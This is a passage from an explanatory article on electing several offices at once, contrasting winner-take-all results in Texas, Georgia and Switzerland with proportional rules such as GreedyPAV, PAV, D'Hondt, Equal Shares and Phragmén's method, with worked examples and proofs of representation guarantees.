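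Elections by district can give a losing party a fair share of seats, or much more. Republicans lost the Senate race by 12 points but won 66 or 67 of the 150 seats in the Texas House, about 44%, which is close to their statewide vote. They also won 24 of the 38 congressional seats, in districts that Republican legislators had redrawn the year before.

Neither the length of the Republican run nor the size of the 2026 result shows how long Democrats will hold these offices. Radcliffe (2026), in *How Texas turned against Ken Paxton*, traces Talarico's victory to the largest cities, formerly Republican suburbs and South Texas, two years after Donald Trump carried the state by 13.7 points. Mike Madrid, a Republican strategist interviewed by Rahman, called the result a rebuke of Trump and the Republicans but still considers Texas conservative. If he is right, a swing of a few points back to the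 Republicans would again flip nearly every office.

### Georgia: a lawsuit, then a shift in the vote

Georgia's Public Service Commission, which helps set gas and electricity prices, has five members with staggered terms. Each member must live in a different district, but the whole state votes on every seat, and a candidate needs a majority to win. Its elections therefore work much like those for a council with numbered posts.

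The majority requirement mattered in 2006, when David Burgess, a Democrat and the only Black candidate who had ever been elected to the commission, led in November but fell short of half the votes and then lost the runoff. As Sanders reports in *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait* (2026), all five members were Republicans from then until the beginning of 2026. On January 5, 2021, Georgia elected two Democrats to the U.S. Senate in runoffs, while on the same ballots the Republican commissioner Lauren McDonald beat Daniel Blackman with about 50.8% of the vote. Democrats won more than 49% of the vote in that contest but had no seats on the commission.

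In 2020 a group of Black voters filed *Rose v. Raffensperger*. After a trial in 2022 a federal judge found that Black voters strongly preferred the same candidates, that most white voters opposed them, and that statewide elections diluted Black votes in violation of Section 2. The state had argued that voters were divided by party rather than race. The judge halted that year's elections for two seats.

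A federal appeals court reversed the decision in November 2023, mainly because the plaintiffs wanted single-member districts and the court held that it could not force Georgia to give up the form of government it had chosen for a statewide body. The ruling did not establish that Black voters had an equal chance under the existing system. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

The majority then shifted to the Democrats. In the delayed elections of November 2025, Democrats Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard each defeated a Republican commissioner with slightly more than 60% of the vote. A year later Hubbard kept his seat and Shelia Edwards won another, giving Democrats three of the five seats. Swartz (2026), in *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights*, attributes the result to anger over rising power bills. Rocha (2026), in *Democrats gain control of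 Georgia board that regulates utilities*, reports that Democrats had not held a majority for 20 years, while Jones (2026), in *Democrats flip control of Georgia utility commission for first time in decades*, reports 30 years.

These elections weaken any claim that the voters who supported Burgess and Blackman could never win under the existing rules. An issue that affected almost every household was enough to change the result. But the 2025 contests were held in a low-turnout, off-year election, and Georgia did not change how it counts votes. The present 3 to 2 split comes from the election calendar, though it may look like a proportional result. The same party won all four contests in 2025 and 2026, and the two remaining Republicans were not on the ballot. If all five seats had been up in November 2025, Democrats would probably have won every one.

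### Switzerland: sharing without a rule that requires it

The Swiss Federal Council is a cabinet of seven members who each head a department. After every general election, the two chambers of parliament, with 246 members in all, sit together and fill the seven seats one after another by secret ballot. Each winner needs an absolute majority of the valid votes. The winners divide the departments among themselves afterwards, so the seats resemble numbered posts more than named ministries.

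In 1848 the liberal and radical camp, which had won a short civil war the year before, took all seven seats on the Swiss Federal Council and held them for 43 years. Catholics were about two-fifths of the population, but the Catholic Conservatives, whose cantons had mostly been on the losing side of the war, had no minister in that time.

The ruling camp included radicals, democrats and moderate liberals, who competed with one another for seats and did not vote as one disciplined party. The ballots were secret, so nobody can measure how often individual members voted together. The outcome shows only that, for each vacancy, enough of them preferred someone from their own camp.

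The sweep ended without a change in the voting rule. From 1874 citizens could force a popular vote on a new federal law by collecting signatures, and the Catholic Conservatives used this right to defeat one government bill after another. In December 1891 voters rejected the government's purchase of a railway company, and the responsible minister, Emil Welti, resigned. Parliament replaced him with Josef Zemp, a Catholic Conservative. The majority could still have filled the seat itself, but the referendums had given it a reason to bring its opponents into the government.

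The convention spread slowly. Catholic Conservatives gained a second seat in 1919, and the farmers' party entered the council in 1929. The Social Democrats won 28.7% of the vote in 1931, more than any other party, but didn't get a minister until 1943. In 1959 the four largest parties agreed to divide the seats 2, 2, 2 and 1, which the Swiss call the magic formula. It remains a custom, whereas in Northern Ireland the law sets out how parties share ministries.

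Custom also lets the majority choose who fills a party's seat. In 2007 parliament refused to re-elect Christoph Blocher, the leading figure of the Swiss People's Party. It instead elected Eveline Widmer-Schlumpf, a member of his party whom it had not nominated, by 125 votes to 115. The People's Party expelled her section of the party and for a time had no minister it recognized as its own. Seat shares can also differ from vote shares. After the 2023 election, the Liberals had two of the seven seats with 14.3% of the vote, while the Centre party had one with 14.1%. The Greens had none with 9.8%, although their proportional share would have been 0.7 of a seat.

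Swiss voters have rejected direct election of the Federal Council three times.

| Vote | Main supporters | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| November 1900 | Social Democrats and some Catholic Conservatives | 35.0% |
| January 1942 | Social Democrats | 32.4% |
| June 2013 | Swiss People's Party | 23.7% |

Each time, the supporters included a party with fewer seats than its votes would suggest. The Social Democrats had no minister in 1900 or 1942. The People's Party had one at the time of the 2013 vote, though a proportional share based on its 26.6% of the vote in 2011 would have been 1.9 seats. Its proposal would have elected ministers by majority vote in a single nationwide constituency, with two seats reserved for the French- and Italian-speaking regions. The government objected that ministers would be campaigning permanently.

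The reserved seats would have protected the language minorities, but the proposal had no protection for a party minority. In parliament, a few party leaders can agree to share seats and keep the agreement for decades, because each will need the others' votes for the next seat. Millions of voters cannot make such an agreement, so a direct election would have needed a counting rule that shares the seats.

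## How does counting all the offices together work?

Shapiro and Talmon count all the offices together with a rule they call GreedyPAV. A ballot loses weight each time one of its choices wins an office. Voters who have won nothing keep their full weight, so a large enough minority eventually outweighs the majority for some office.

### The steps

1. Give every ballot a weight of 1.
2. For each candidate in an open office, add up the weights of the ballots that approve that candidate.
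3. Elect the candidate with the highest total, whatever the office, and close that office.
4. Lower the weight of every ballot that approved the new winner. A ballot with u winners on it now has weight 1/(u + 1), which is one half after one winner, a third after two and a quarter after three.
5. Return to step 2 until no office is open.

Closing the office in step 3 adapts this committee rule to offices. For example, once a Green has won health, the Orange candidate for health drops out.

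With 62 Green and 38 Orange voters and five ministries, the count goes like this:

| Round | Weight of a Green ballot | Weight of an Orange ballot | Total for each Green candidate | Total for each Orange candidate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 62 | 38 | Green |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 31 | 38 | Orange |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 31 | 19 | Green |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 20.7 | 19 | Green |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 15.5 | 19 | Orange |

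The Green slate wins three ministries and the Orange slate two, close to their proportional shares of 3.1 and 1.9. The fourth round was the closest. With 60 Green voters and 40 Orange voters, that round would have tied at 20 each, but the final result would still have been 3 to 2.

The weights come from Proportional Approval Voting, or PAV, which scores a whole cabinet instead of filling one office at a time. A voter who approves u of the winners adds 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/u to the cabinet's score, and the cabinet with the highest score wins. A Green sweep scores 62 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 141.6. A 4 to 1 split scores 167.2, a 3 to 2 split 170.7, and a 2 to 3 split 162.7. In GreedyPAV, a candidate's total in any round equals the amount that electing them would add to this score, so each round elects the candidate who adds the most.

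### With separate blocs, the result is the D'Hondt method

Many countries already divide parliamentary seats in this way using the D'Hondt method, which gives out seats one at a time, each to the party with the largest value of votes/(seats already won + 1). Brill, Laslier and Skowron (2016), in *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods*, report that more than 40 countries use it, and prove that PAV gives the same result when every voter approves all the candidates of one party and no others.

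GreedyPAV also matches the D'Hondt method when filling separate offices, provided that each bloc has its own candidate for every office and its members approve nobody else. If a bloc has v voters and has won s offices, each of its ballots has weight 1/(s + 1), so each of its remaining candidates has a total of v/(s + 1). The bloc with the largest total wins the next office. Each bloc then loses its candidate for that office but still has one for every open office. If a bloc had no candidate for transport, the results could differ, because transport might be the last open office when that bloc had the largest total.

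Suppose a minority with a share m of the voters faces a single majority bloc and has won nothing when only one of the k offices is left. The majority has won k − 1 offices, so its candidate's total, as a share of the electorate, is (1 − m)/k. The minority's candidate still has m. The minority therefore wins the last office if

m > (1 − m)/k, that is, m > 1/(k + 1).

By the same reasoning, it wins at least l offices if m is greater than l/(k + 1). *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* (Janson, 2016) gives this as the exact share a party needs for l seats when two parties compete under D'Hondt.

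| Offices | Share needed for one office | Share needed for two offices | Offices won by 38% | Offices won by 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 7.7% | 15.4% | 4 | 6 |

In 1978, 38% of registered voters in Burke County were Black. If turnout had been equal, a minority of that size voting as a bloc would have won two of the five commission seats.

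With more than two blocs, a share above 1/(k + 1) is still enough, and a smaller share may be enough too. When 40 Green, 35 Orange and 25 Violet voters elected five ministers separately, Green won them all. Under GreedyPAV, the first three ministries go to Green, Orange and Violet with totals of 40, 35 and 25. Green then wins the fourth with 20 and Orange the fifth with 17.5, so Green and Orange get two ministries each and Violet gets one.

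Small blocs can still end up with nothing. In an example from Brill and his co-authors, D'Hondt divides ten seats among parties with 48, 39, 7 and 6 votes, giving them 6, 4, 0 and 0. GreedyPAV would divide ten offices the same way, leaving 13 voters without a minister, compared with 52 under separate counts. The Sainte-Laguë method, which divides by 1, 3, 5 and so on instead of 1, 2, 3, gives 4, 4, 1 and 1. PAV's weights are therefore one way of being proportional, and they favor large blocs somewhat more than Sainte-Laguë's do.

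### Which offices each side wins

The 3 to 2 result does not determine who runs the health ministry, because that depends on how ties are broken. In the first round all five Green candidates are tied at 62, and in the second all the remaining Orange candidates are tied at 38. If officials break ties in the order health, education, finance, justice, transport, Green wins health, finance and justice, and Orange wins education and transport. With the same ballots and the reverse order, Orange wins justice and health.

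Exact ties like this are unlikely among millions of voters, but small differences in support have the same effect. Suppose six Green and four Orange voters elect three ministers, and a few leave a ministry blank on their ballots.

| Ministry | Green approvals (of 6) | Orange approvals (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 6 | 4 |
| Finance | 5 | 3 |
| Transport | 5 | 4 |

Green wins health with 6, and each Green ballot then counts for one half. The Green candidates for finance and transport now have 2.5 each, while the Orange candidates have 3 for finance and 4 for transport, so Orange wins transport with the highest total. Green then wins finance by 2.5 to 1.5. If the Orange voter who left finance blank had left transport blank instead, Orange would still have won one ministry, but it would have been finance, with transport going to Green.

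All four Orange voters also approved the Orange candidate for health, but that office was filled before their ballots had gained any advantage. The majority tends to first win the office on which it is most united, and the minority then wins from among the offices that are left. The count does not reflect that health may matter more to everyone than transport.

When officials settle ties by lot, the method of drawing can affect each side's chances. Suppose 75 Green and 25 Orange voters are filling three offices. Green wins the first two with scores of 75 and 37.5, and the two sides tie at 25 for the third. If two Greens stand for that office and every Green voter approves both, a draw among the tied names gives Green two chances in three. Janson notes the same effect in committee elections, where a party with many candidates is more likely to win a draw. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval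 Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2020) assumes that any random choice takes place before the count, which then follows a fixed order. For offices, drawing lots to fix the order of the blocs or slates would remove the advantage of extra names, but the rule would then have to take slates into account, which GreedyPAV otherwise never does.

### When ballots overlap

Real voters do not all follow one slate. Three voters and three offices are enough to show what happens then.

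| Voter | Health (a or b) | Education (c or d) | Finance (e or f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | e |
| 2 | a | c | e and f |
| 3 | b | d | f |

Under separate counts, a and c win by 2 to 1, and e and f tie at 2. Under GreedyPAV, a, c, e and f all start with 2. If ties go to the earlier letter, a wins health, and the ballots of voters 1 and 2 then count for half. Candidates c and e now have 1 each, and f wins finance with 1.5, half a vote from voter 2 and a whole one from voter 3. In education, c then beats d by 1/2 + 1/3, or about 0.83, to 0.5. Voter 1 approves two of the three winners and voter 2 approves all three. Voter 3 approves one, but would have approved none if e had won finance.

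If e had won the first tie, voters 1 and 2 would each have counted for one half, and all four candidates for health and education would have had a total of 1. If candidate a then won the next tie, d would beat c by 1 to 0.67. The winners a, d and e also give voter 3 one office, but voter 2 approves only two winners instead of three. So the way a tie is broken can unnecessarily reduce the number of winners a voter approves, as well as change how offices are divided between fixed sides.

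Suppose again that 25 of the 62 Green voters also approve the Orange candidate for transport, giving that candidate 63 approvals. Under joint counting, this is the highest total for any office, so the candidate wins in the first round. The 25 crossover ballots and the 38 Orange ballots then count half each, while the other 37 Green ballots still count in full. Green wins the next two offices by 49.5 to 19 and 26.8 to 19. Orange wins the fourth round by 19 to 18.6, and Green takes the last office by 18.6 to 12.7.

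The result is again 3 to 2. Separate counts would have given Orange only transport. The 25 crossover voters approve four of the five winners, more than anyone else does. Their ballots lost weight as a result, which let Orange narrowly win a second office.

Candidates whom everyone likes can have the opposite effect. Janson recounts an example with nine seats, which can be adapted to nine offices. Suppose 4,200 voters and 1,710 voters agree on the same candidates for three offices and on nobody for the other six. The three shared candidates win first, which reduces the weight of every ballot to a quarter. The larger group then wins every remaining office. Even for the last one, its candidate scores 4,200/9, or about 467, against 1,710/4, or about 428, for the smaller group's candidate. If only the six contested offices had been counted, D'Hondt's method would have divided them 4 to 2.

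Whether the smaller group has been wronged depends on what one counts. It makes up 28.9% of the voters and approves of three of the nine ministers, or 33.3%, so by that measure it is slightly overrepresented. But the larger group approves of all nine. Someone who thinks that a minister everybody accepts should not count against anyone's share would prefer a rule that gives such a winner less weight in those shares. Phragmén's rule, an alternative from the 1890s, gives the 4 to 2 split here.

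### One office at a time or the whole cabinet at once

When every ballot follows one slate, GreedyPAV and full PAV agree on how many offices each bloc gets. With overlapping ballots they can part ways, because GreedyPAV never reconsiders an office that it has closed. Lackner and Skowron give an example for committees that also works for two offices. Let a and d stand for health and b and c for finance, with 23 voters:

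- 6 approve a and d
- 5 approve c and d
- 5 approve only c
- 4 approve only b
- 3 approve a and b

GreedyPAV first elects d to health, because d has the most approvals, 11. For finance, c gets five full votes and five half votes from voters who already approve d, for a total of 7.5, and beats b, who has 7. Together, d and c score 18.5 and leave seven voters with no winner they approve. Full PAV elects a and c, who score 19 because 19 voters each approve one of them, and leaves only four voters without a winner. GreedyPAV doesn't find this pair because it chooses d while every ballot still has full weight.

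The argument for the simpler, greedy version of PAV is that the best cabinet can be hard to find. The Israeli survey's twelve ministries allow about 17 million cabinets, which a computer can still check one by one, but each extra office with four candidates multiplies the number by four. For committees, the 2026 paper *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* lists the greedy version among the rules that computers can work out quickly. However, Brill, Freeman and colleagues (2022) note in *Phragmén's Voting Methods and Justified Representation* that full PAV always gives large, like-minded groups a certain level of representation in a committee, while the greedy version can fail to meet even a weaker standard.

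### Counting by hand and replacing a winner

Shapiro and Talmon also point out that a paper-and-pencil count is possible. One way is to sort the ballots into piles by how many winners they name. All the ballots start in a single pile. After each round, the counters move the ballots that name the new winner up one pile, then tally each remaining candidate in every pile. A candidate's total is the tally from the pile with no winners, plus half the tally from the pile with one winner, plus a third of the tally from the pile with two, and so on.

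With five offices, the counters can avoid fractions by multiplying all the ballot values by 60, so that each ballot is worth 60, 30, 20, 15 or 12 points, depending on its pile. In the last round of the worked example, the Green candidate has 62 × 15 = 930 points and the Orange candidate has 38 × 30 = 1,140.

The arithmetic is easy, but a joint count is harder to organize than separate counts. A polling station can now report one number per candidate, only once. GreedyPAV depends on which candidates are approved together on a ballot, so each station would have to report new totals after each winner is chosen, or send its ballots or a record of them to a central office.

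A winner may also decline the post. Shapiro and Talmon would then refill only that office, using the weights the ballots have at that point. Recounting all the offices without that person can unseat the winners of other offices. Suppose ties are broken in the order health, education, finance, justice, transport, and Green therefore holds health, finance and justice. The Green health minister declines, but a second Green also stood for health, and 60 of the 62 Green voters approved both candidates.

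If officials recount all five ministries after the resignation, the Green candidate for education comes first with 62, ahead of the second Green candidate for health with 60. Green therefore takes education from the Orange candidate who had won it. Orange then wins health in the second round, so the two sides swap ministries, and the other three stay as they were. If officials refill only health, each side has two ministers left and every ballot counts one third. The second Green candidate wins health by 20 to 12.7, and the other ministers keep their posts.

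For this to work, a winner who declines must stop counting against the voters who approved that candidate. Suppose the Orange minister for education declines and another Orange candidate is available whom all 38 voters approved. With one Orange minister left, those ballots are worth one half each, and the replacement wins by 19 to 15.5. If the ballots stayed at one third, as though the minister had not declined, Green would win by 15.5 to 12.7. A bloc also needs to approve a second candidate for the ministry, because with only two candidates for each ministry, as in the original example, any vacancy goes to the other side.

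### Thiele's rule and its use in Sweden

Thorvald Thiele, a Danish astronomer and mathematician, published the rule in 1895, long before it was applied to offices. The Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén had proposed his own method the year before. Both wanted voters to keep choosing individual candidates, with no formal role for parties, and wanted to stop the largest party from taking every seat.

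As Janson explains, Thiele assumed that a voter gets a certain satisfaction from each successful candidate on the ballot, and he looked for the set of winners with the greatest total satisfaction. For a proportional result, he valued a voter's first successful candidate at 1, the second at 1/2, the third at 1/3 and so on, which is PAV. He saw that comparing every set was impractical, since 30 candidates for 10 seats allow 30,045,015 possible sets, so he offered two shortcuts. One, the ancestor of GreedyPAV, adds winners one by one. The other starts with all the candidates and removes the weakest one by one. Thiele preferred the second because people elected first might think themselves superior to their colleagues.

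Thiele thought that the right values depended on the purpose of the election, and he reserved the proportional values for bodies that represent a society. In a governing body, he thought, each new member is as important as the one before, so every winner should count fully. This means electing the candidates with the most approvals, which for separate offices is the same as counting each office separately.

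Using GreedyPAV to elect ministers therefore means rejecting Thiele's own advice about when to use it. His argument carries some weight, because a second ministry is probably worth as much to the Green voters as the first, not half as much. But Tenow, a critic whom Janson cites, thought Thiele had chosen the satisfaction values to produce the results he wanted. On that reading, the fractions are a way to share out seats rather than a measure of what voters feel, and whether to use them for a cabinet depends on whether its seats should be shared among groups of voters.

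Sweden adopted Thiele's step-by-step method in 1909, along with universal suffrage for men. The D'Hondt method divided the seats among the parties, and Thiele's method then helped choose each party's winners. It applied only to seats that a separate ranking rule had not already filled. Under that rule, for example, if more than half of a party's ballots had the same name at the top, that person took the party's first seat. In the 1911 elections, Thiele's method chose only 21 of the 150 members of the upper chamber and 18 of the 230 members of the lower chamber.

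Even so, it caused complaints. In an example from the official inquiry that followed, a party with 880 voters wins two seats. Of these voters, 570 list A, B and C in that order, 290 list B and C, and 20 list only C. A wins the first seat under the ranking rule. Thiele's method, which ignores the order of the names, then gives C the second seat over B by 595 to 575, although all but 20 voters put B ahead of C. Part of the problem is combining a rule that uses the order with one that does not. But the inquiry, whose four members included Phragmén, also found faults in Thiele's method itself, and in 1921 a ranked version of Phragmén's method replaced it.

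A ranked version of Thiele's method survived in Swedish local councils, where it decided which members of a party group got committee seats. It seldom mattered there, because councillors voted for agreed lists. On July 1, 2022, *SFS2022 629* (2022), a law in Sweden's official statute series, Svensk författningssamling, repealed the 1992 act that governed those elections. None of them filled separate offices. For elections that do, Lashover and colleagues wrote a web application, ourGovernment, which takes a file of offices, candidates and ballots and returns a winner for each office.

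## What share of the offices can a minority be guaranteed?

Under GreedyPAV the 38 Orange voters won two of the five ministries, but that result depended on how the other 62 voted. Those 62 formed a single bloc, and the D'Hondt thresholds apply only to such blocs. A guarantee has to hold however the other voters fill in their ballots. It also has to work without an official list of minorities, because a ballot shows only which candidates a voter approved.

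Researchers first worked out such guarantees for committees. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014) introduced the basic one, under which every large enough group of voters with shared preferences gets at least one representative. When voters are filling offices instead, a group "agrees" in an office if there is at least one candidate for that office whom every member approves. Members may also approve other candidates and need not belong to the same party.

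### Three guarantees

Suppose a group agrees in p offices, in an election with n voters. Chandak and colleagues use three guarantees of increasing strength:

- Justified representation (JR): if the group has at least n/p members, at least one of them approves at least one winner.
- Proportional justified representation (PJR): if the group has at least l·n/p members, there are at least l offices whose winner some member approves.
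- Extended justified representation (EJR): if the group has at least l·n/p members, at least one of them approves at least l winners.

Suppose 25 of 100 voters agree on health, education, finance and justice but not on transport. Because they agree on four offices and 100/4 is 25, JR requires that at least one of them approve at least one of the five ministers. JR would not require this for a group of 24 that agreed on only those four offices.

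Suppose 40 of the 100 voters agree in all five ministries. Under PJR they have a claim to two, since 40 is 2 × 100/5. Twenty of them also approve a second candidate for health, and the other twenty a second candidate for education. If those two candidates win and the group's other choices all lose, the outcome still satisfies PJR, because in both health and education some of the group approve the winner.

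The same outcome fails EJR. Every member approves exactly one minister, and EJR requires at least one member to approve two.

A group with a share α of the voters that agrees on p offices is entitled to α × p winners, rounded down. The Orange voters are entitled to one ministry (0.38 × 5 = 1.9) and the Green voters to three (0.62 × 5 = 3.1). A Green sweep therefore violates all three guarantees, while results of 4 to 1 and 3 to 2 satisfy them.

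EJR guarantees l winners to only one member of a group, but once that member is set aside, the guarantee applies again to those who remain. Suppose that 120 voters fill twelve offices and 60 of them agree on every office. At least one of the 60 must approve at least six winners. The remaining 59 are enough to guarantee one of them five winners, and the same holds after each further removal until fewer than 50 remain. So ten more members approve at least five winners each, the next ten at least four, and so on. At most nine members approve no winners, and the average is at least 2.6 winners per member. Sánchez-Fernández, Elkind and colleagues (2016), in *Proportional Justified Representation*, proved the general bound for committees, an average of at least (l − 1)/2. PJR gives no comparable guarantee about the average.

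### Groups that agree in only some offices

Each guarantee also has a weak form, which protects only groups that agree on every office. A group that disagrees about the transport office, for example, has no protection under it. The full form still covers that group, but the fewer offices a group agrees on, the more members it needs for the same number of winners. The table gives the numbers for 100 voters and five offices.

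| Offices in which the group agrees | Members needed for one winner | For two winners | For three winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 4 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 3 | 34 | 67 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | no claim |
| 1 | 100 | no claim | no claim |

Chandak and colleagues called the weak form EJR and the full form strong EJR in an earlier version of their paper, and some later papers still use the old names.

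Aziz and Lee (2017) show in *Sub-committee Approval Voting and Generalised Justified Representation Axioms* that no rule can always meet the simpler guarantee of a winner for every group of n/k voters that shares a candidate in any office. Suppose there are two offices and two voters, who back different candidates for the first office and nobody for the second. Each voter is half the electorate and so is owed a winner, but only one of their candidates can win the first office. The same thing happens with 50 voters on each side. Aziz and Lee call this guarantee "span-wise" justified representation, and they show that it is computationally hard to determine whether a given election has an outcome that satisfies it.

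### Why PAV satisfies EJR

Chandak and colleagues prove that the cabinet with the highest PAV score, to which a voter's u-th approved winner adds 1/u, always satisfies EJR.

Suppose it did not. Then some group S of at least l·n/p voters agrees in p offices, but every member approves at most l − 1 winners. For each of those p offices, consider how the score changes if we replace only that office's winner with a candidate whom all of S approves.

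1. A member of S who approves u winners gains 1/(u + 1) from any swap that removes someone that member did not approve. Since u is at most l − 1, the gain is at least 1/l. This happens in at least p − (l − 1) of the p offices, so the swaps together bring S at least |S|(p − l + 1)/l.
2. A voter outside S who approves u winners loses at most 1/u from a swap that removes one of them. This can happen at most u times, so the voter loses at most 1 over all the swaps. The losses add up to at most n − |S|.
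3. The sum of the changes is therefore at least |S|(p − l + 1)/l − (n − |S|), which simplifies to |S|(p + 1)/l − n.
4. Since |S| is at least l·n/p, this sum is at least n(p + 1)/p − n = n/p, which is positive.

If the changes in score add up to a positive number, at least one swap gives a cabinet with a higher score. This contradicts the choice of the highest-scoring cabinet.

In the Green sweep, replacing any one Green minister with an Orange one gains 38 points from the Orange voters and loses 62/5 = 12.4 from the Green voters, a net gain of 25.6. Summed over the five offices, these gains total 128, which equals 38 × 6/1 − 100.

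The calculation also proves a little more than EJR. The sum in step 3 is positive whenever |S| is larger than l·n/(p + 1), so under PAV any group S above that size has a member who approves at least l winners. For two winners out of five, the threshold is 33.3 voters. There are 38 Orange voters, so PAV gives them two ministries however the other 62 voters fill in their ballots. This is the D'Hondt threshold for two blocs, l/(k + 1), but it doesn't assume that everyone else belongs to a bloc.

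With 100 voters and five offices, PAV guarantees an approved winner to every group of 34 voters that agrees on a candidate in two offices, and no rule can guarantee this to every group of 32. Chandak and colleagues show this limit with an artificial election that also works at this size. Health and education each have one candidate for every possible group of 32 voters, approved by exactly that group. For the other three offices, no two voters approve the same candidate. The winners for health and education therefore satisfy at most 64 voters, and the other three winners satisfy at most one each. That leaves at least 33 voters without a winner they approve, although any 32 of them agree on a candidate for health and on another for education.

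The guarantee also depends on the weights. In committee elections, Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues show that a rule of PAV's type satisfies even PJR only with the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The Sainte-Laguë weights 1, 1/3, 1/5, which favor small blocs more, must therefore give some large group fewer seats than PJR requires in some elections.

### Why the proof does not cover GreedyPAV

The proof works because no single swap can improve PAV's cabinet. GreedyPAV never changes an office once it is filled, so a single swap may still improve its cabinet.

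Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues proved that GreedyPAV satisfies JR for committees of up to five seats and can fail it with six or more. They treated the ballots as unknowns and used linear programming to find the largest total the last winner can have when a group is left without a winner. With five seats or fewer, that total is always less than a fair share of the voters, but with six it can reach 20.4% of the voters outside the group, just above the safe limit of one-fifth.

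The positive half of this result also holds for offices. The argument compares each winner only with candidates who win in later rounds, and those candidates were still available because their offices were still open. Under GreedyPAV with up to five offices, any group that has at least n/k voters and agrees in every office therefore has at least one member who approves a winner. The argument does not cover groups that agree in only some offices.

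The failure also carries over from committees to elections for several offices. With six seats, the smallest committee example without ties has 108 voters. It becomes an election for six offices if each of its six winning candidates stands for a different office against one opponent. The same 18 voters approve all six opponents and nobody else, while the other 90 approve various combinations of the six winners. The 18 are exactly a sixth of the electorate and agree in every office, so even weak JR entitles them to a winner, but all six opponents lose.

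| Round | Winner's total | Total for the 18 voters' candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 18 |
| 2 | 27.5 | 18 |
| 3 | 22.33 | 18 |
| 4 | 19.08 | 18 |
| 5 | 18.08 | 18 |
| 6 | 18.03 | 18 |

The 18 voters lose the last office by about 0.03 of a vote, so they approve none of the winners. The mistake was in the first round. All 38 voters who approved the first winner also approve at least two of the later ones, so by the end the first winner adds only 10.95 to the PAV score. Replacing the first winner with their opponent would raise the score by 7.05, and all 108 voters would approve at least one winner.

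Chandak and colleagues adapt the committee example by repeating its ballots for six rounds, and conclude that the step-by-step rule fails weak PJR. Page, Shapiro and Talmon had conjectured that it satisfied at least weak JR. In another example, from Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues, 1,000 of 5,992 voters lose all six seats. Having more offices does not prevent this. Suppose there are six more offices, each with a candidate supported only by a different group of 1,001 new voters, and the 1,000 also have a candidate for each. The 1,000 are now more than a twelfth of the 11,998 voters, but they lose all twelve offices.

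Lashover and colleagues write that GreedyPAV maintains "Global Justified Representation", which they describe as a guarantee that every group of a certain size that agrees on at least one candidate has a winner its members agree on. They do not give the size. If the size is n/k, the example from Aziz and Lee shows that no rule can guarantee this, and the 108-voter example shows that GreedyPAV can violate the guarantee even for groups that agree in every office. Page, Shapiro and Talmon base their own case for the rule on simulations.

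With six offices, at least, the shortfall is small. Any group of 17% (JR requires 16.7%) that agrees in every office will get a winner, because the last winner's total cannot exceed about 20.4% of the voters outside the group. In the example, a nineteenth member would have won the group the fifth office.

### The Method of Equal Shares

Peters and Skowron proposed the Method of Equal Shares in 2020, and some cities have used it to let residents divide up part of a budget. In the version for offices, each of the n voters starts with one imaginary coin and each of the k offices costs n/k coins, so the voters together have just enough to fill every office.

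1. For each candidate in an open office, work out the smallest equal payment with which the candidate's supporters could cover the price. A supporter with less money left than that pays everything they have.
2. Elect the candidate with the smallest payment and collect the money.
3. Repeat until no candidate's supporters can afford an open office.

With 100 voters and five ministries, each ministry costs 20 coins. Each Green voter pays 20/62, or about 0.323, for a Green minister, and each Orange voter pays 20/38, or about 0.526, for an Orange one. The Green voters buy three ministries and have 0.032 of a coin left each, 2 coins in all. The Orange voters buy one and have 0.474 left each, 18 coins in all. Neither side can pay for the fifth ministry, so the method stops with three Green ministers, one Orange minister and one ministry unfilled.

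The result then depends on how that office is filled. A majority vote gives it to Green, for a total of 4 to 1. Raising everyone's starting budget a little and running the method again gives it to Orange, for a total of 3 to 2. The Orange voters can buy a second ministry once each voter starts with 1.053 coins, while the Green voters need 1.290 for a fourth.

The method satisfies weak EJR. Take a group that agrees in every office and whose size is at least l times the price of an office. While each member still has 1/l of a coin, the group can buy any open office for at most 1/l each, so the method charges no member more than that. If every member approved at most l − 1 winners, each would have at least 1/l left at the end. The group could then still afford any open office, so the method could not have stopped with an office unfilled. But filling every office uses all the money, which would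 leave the members with nothing. So some member must approve at least l winners.

The method can fail even JR for groups that agree in only some offices. Skowron and Górecki describe elections in which everyone abstains on half the questions. Suppose the same 62 Green and 38 Orange voters fill ten offices, but nobody approves anyone for five of them. An office now costs 10 coins, so the Green voters' 62 coins pay for all five contested offices. The Orange voters agree in five offices and have a claim to at least one, but they get none. Their 38 coins go unspent because the contested offices are already filled. PAV would give them two of the five.

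Blank ballots are not the only cause. Chandak and colleagues give an example with ten decisions in which a minority of 30% agrees on the first seven and scatters its votes on the other three. The majority spends all its money on those seven, the method stops, and the usual ways of finishing the count give the majority the rest. However, whenever the method fills every office by itself, the outcome satisfies PJR, because all the money has been spent and a group's money can only have gone to winners whom some member approves.

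### Phragmén's sequential rule

Under Phragmén's rule, voters have no fixed budget but earn imaginary money at the same steady rate, and a candidate wins when their supporters can together pay for the office. Chandak and colleagues use a version that fills the offices in a set order and tracks each voter's total payments. Each office goes to the candidate whose supporters can cover its price while keeping the highest total among those who pay as low as possible. Supporters who have already paid more than that level pay nothing for that office.

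Suppose that an office costs 100 coins and each voter earns one coin a minute. In the two-bloc example, the running total then equals the minute at which a bloc can afford its next office.

| Office | Green running total if Green wins | Orange running total if Orange wins | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 2.63 | Green |
| 2 | 3.23 | 2.63 | Orange |
| 3 | 3.23 | 5.26 | Green |
| 4 | 4.84 | 5.26 | Green |
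| 5 | 6.45 | 5.26 | Orange |

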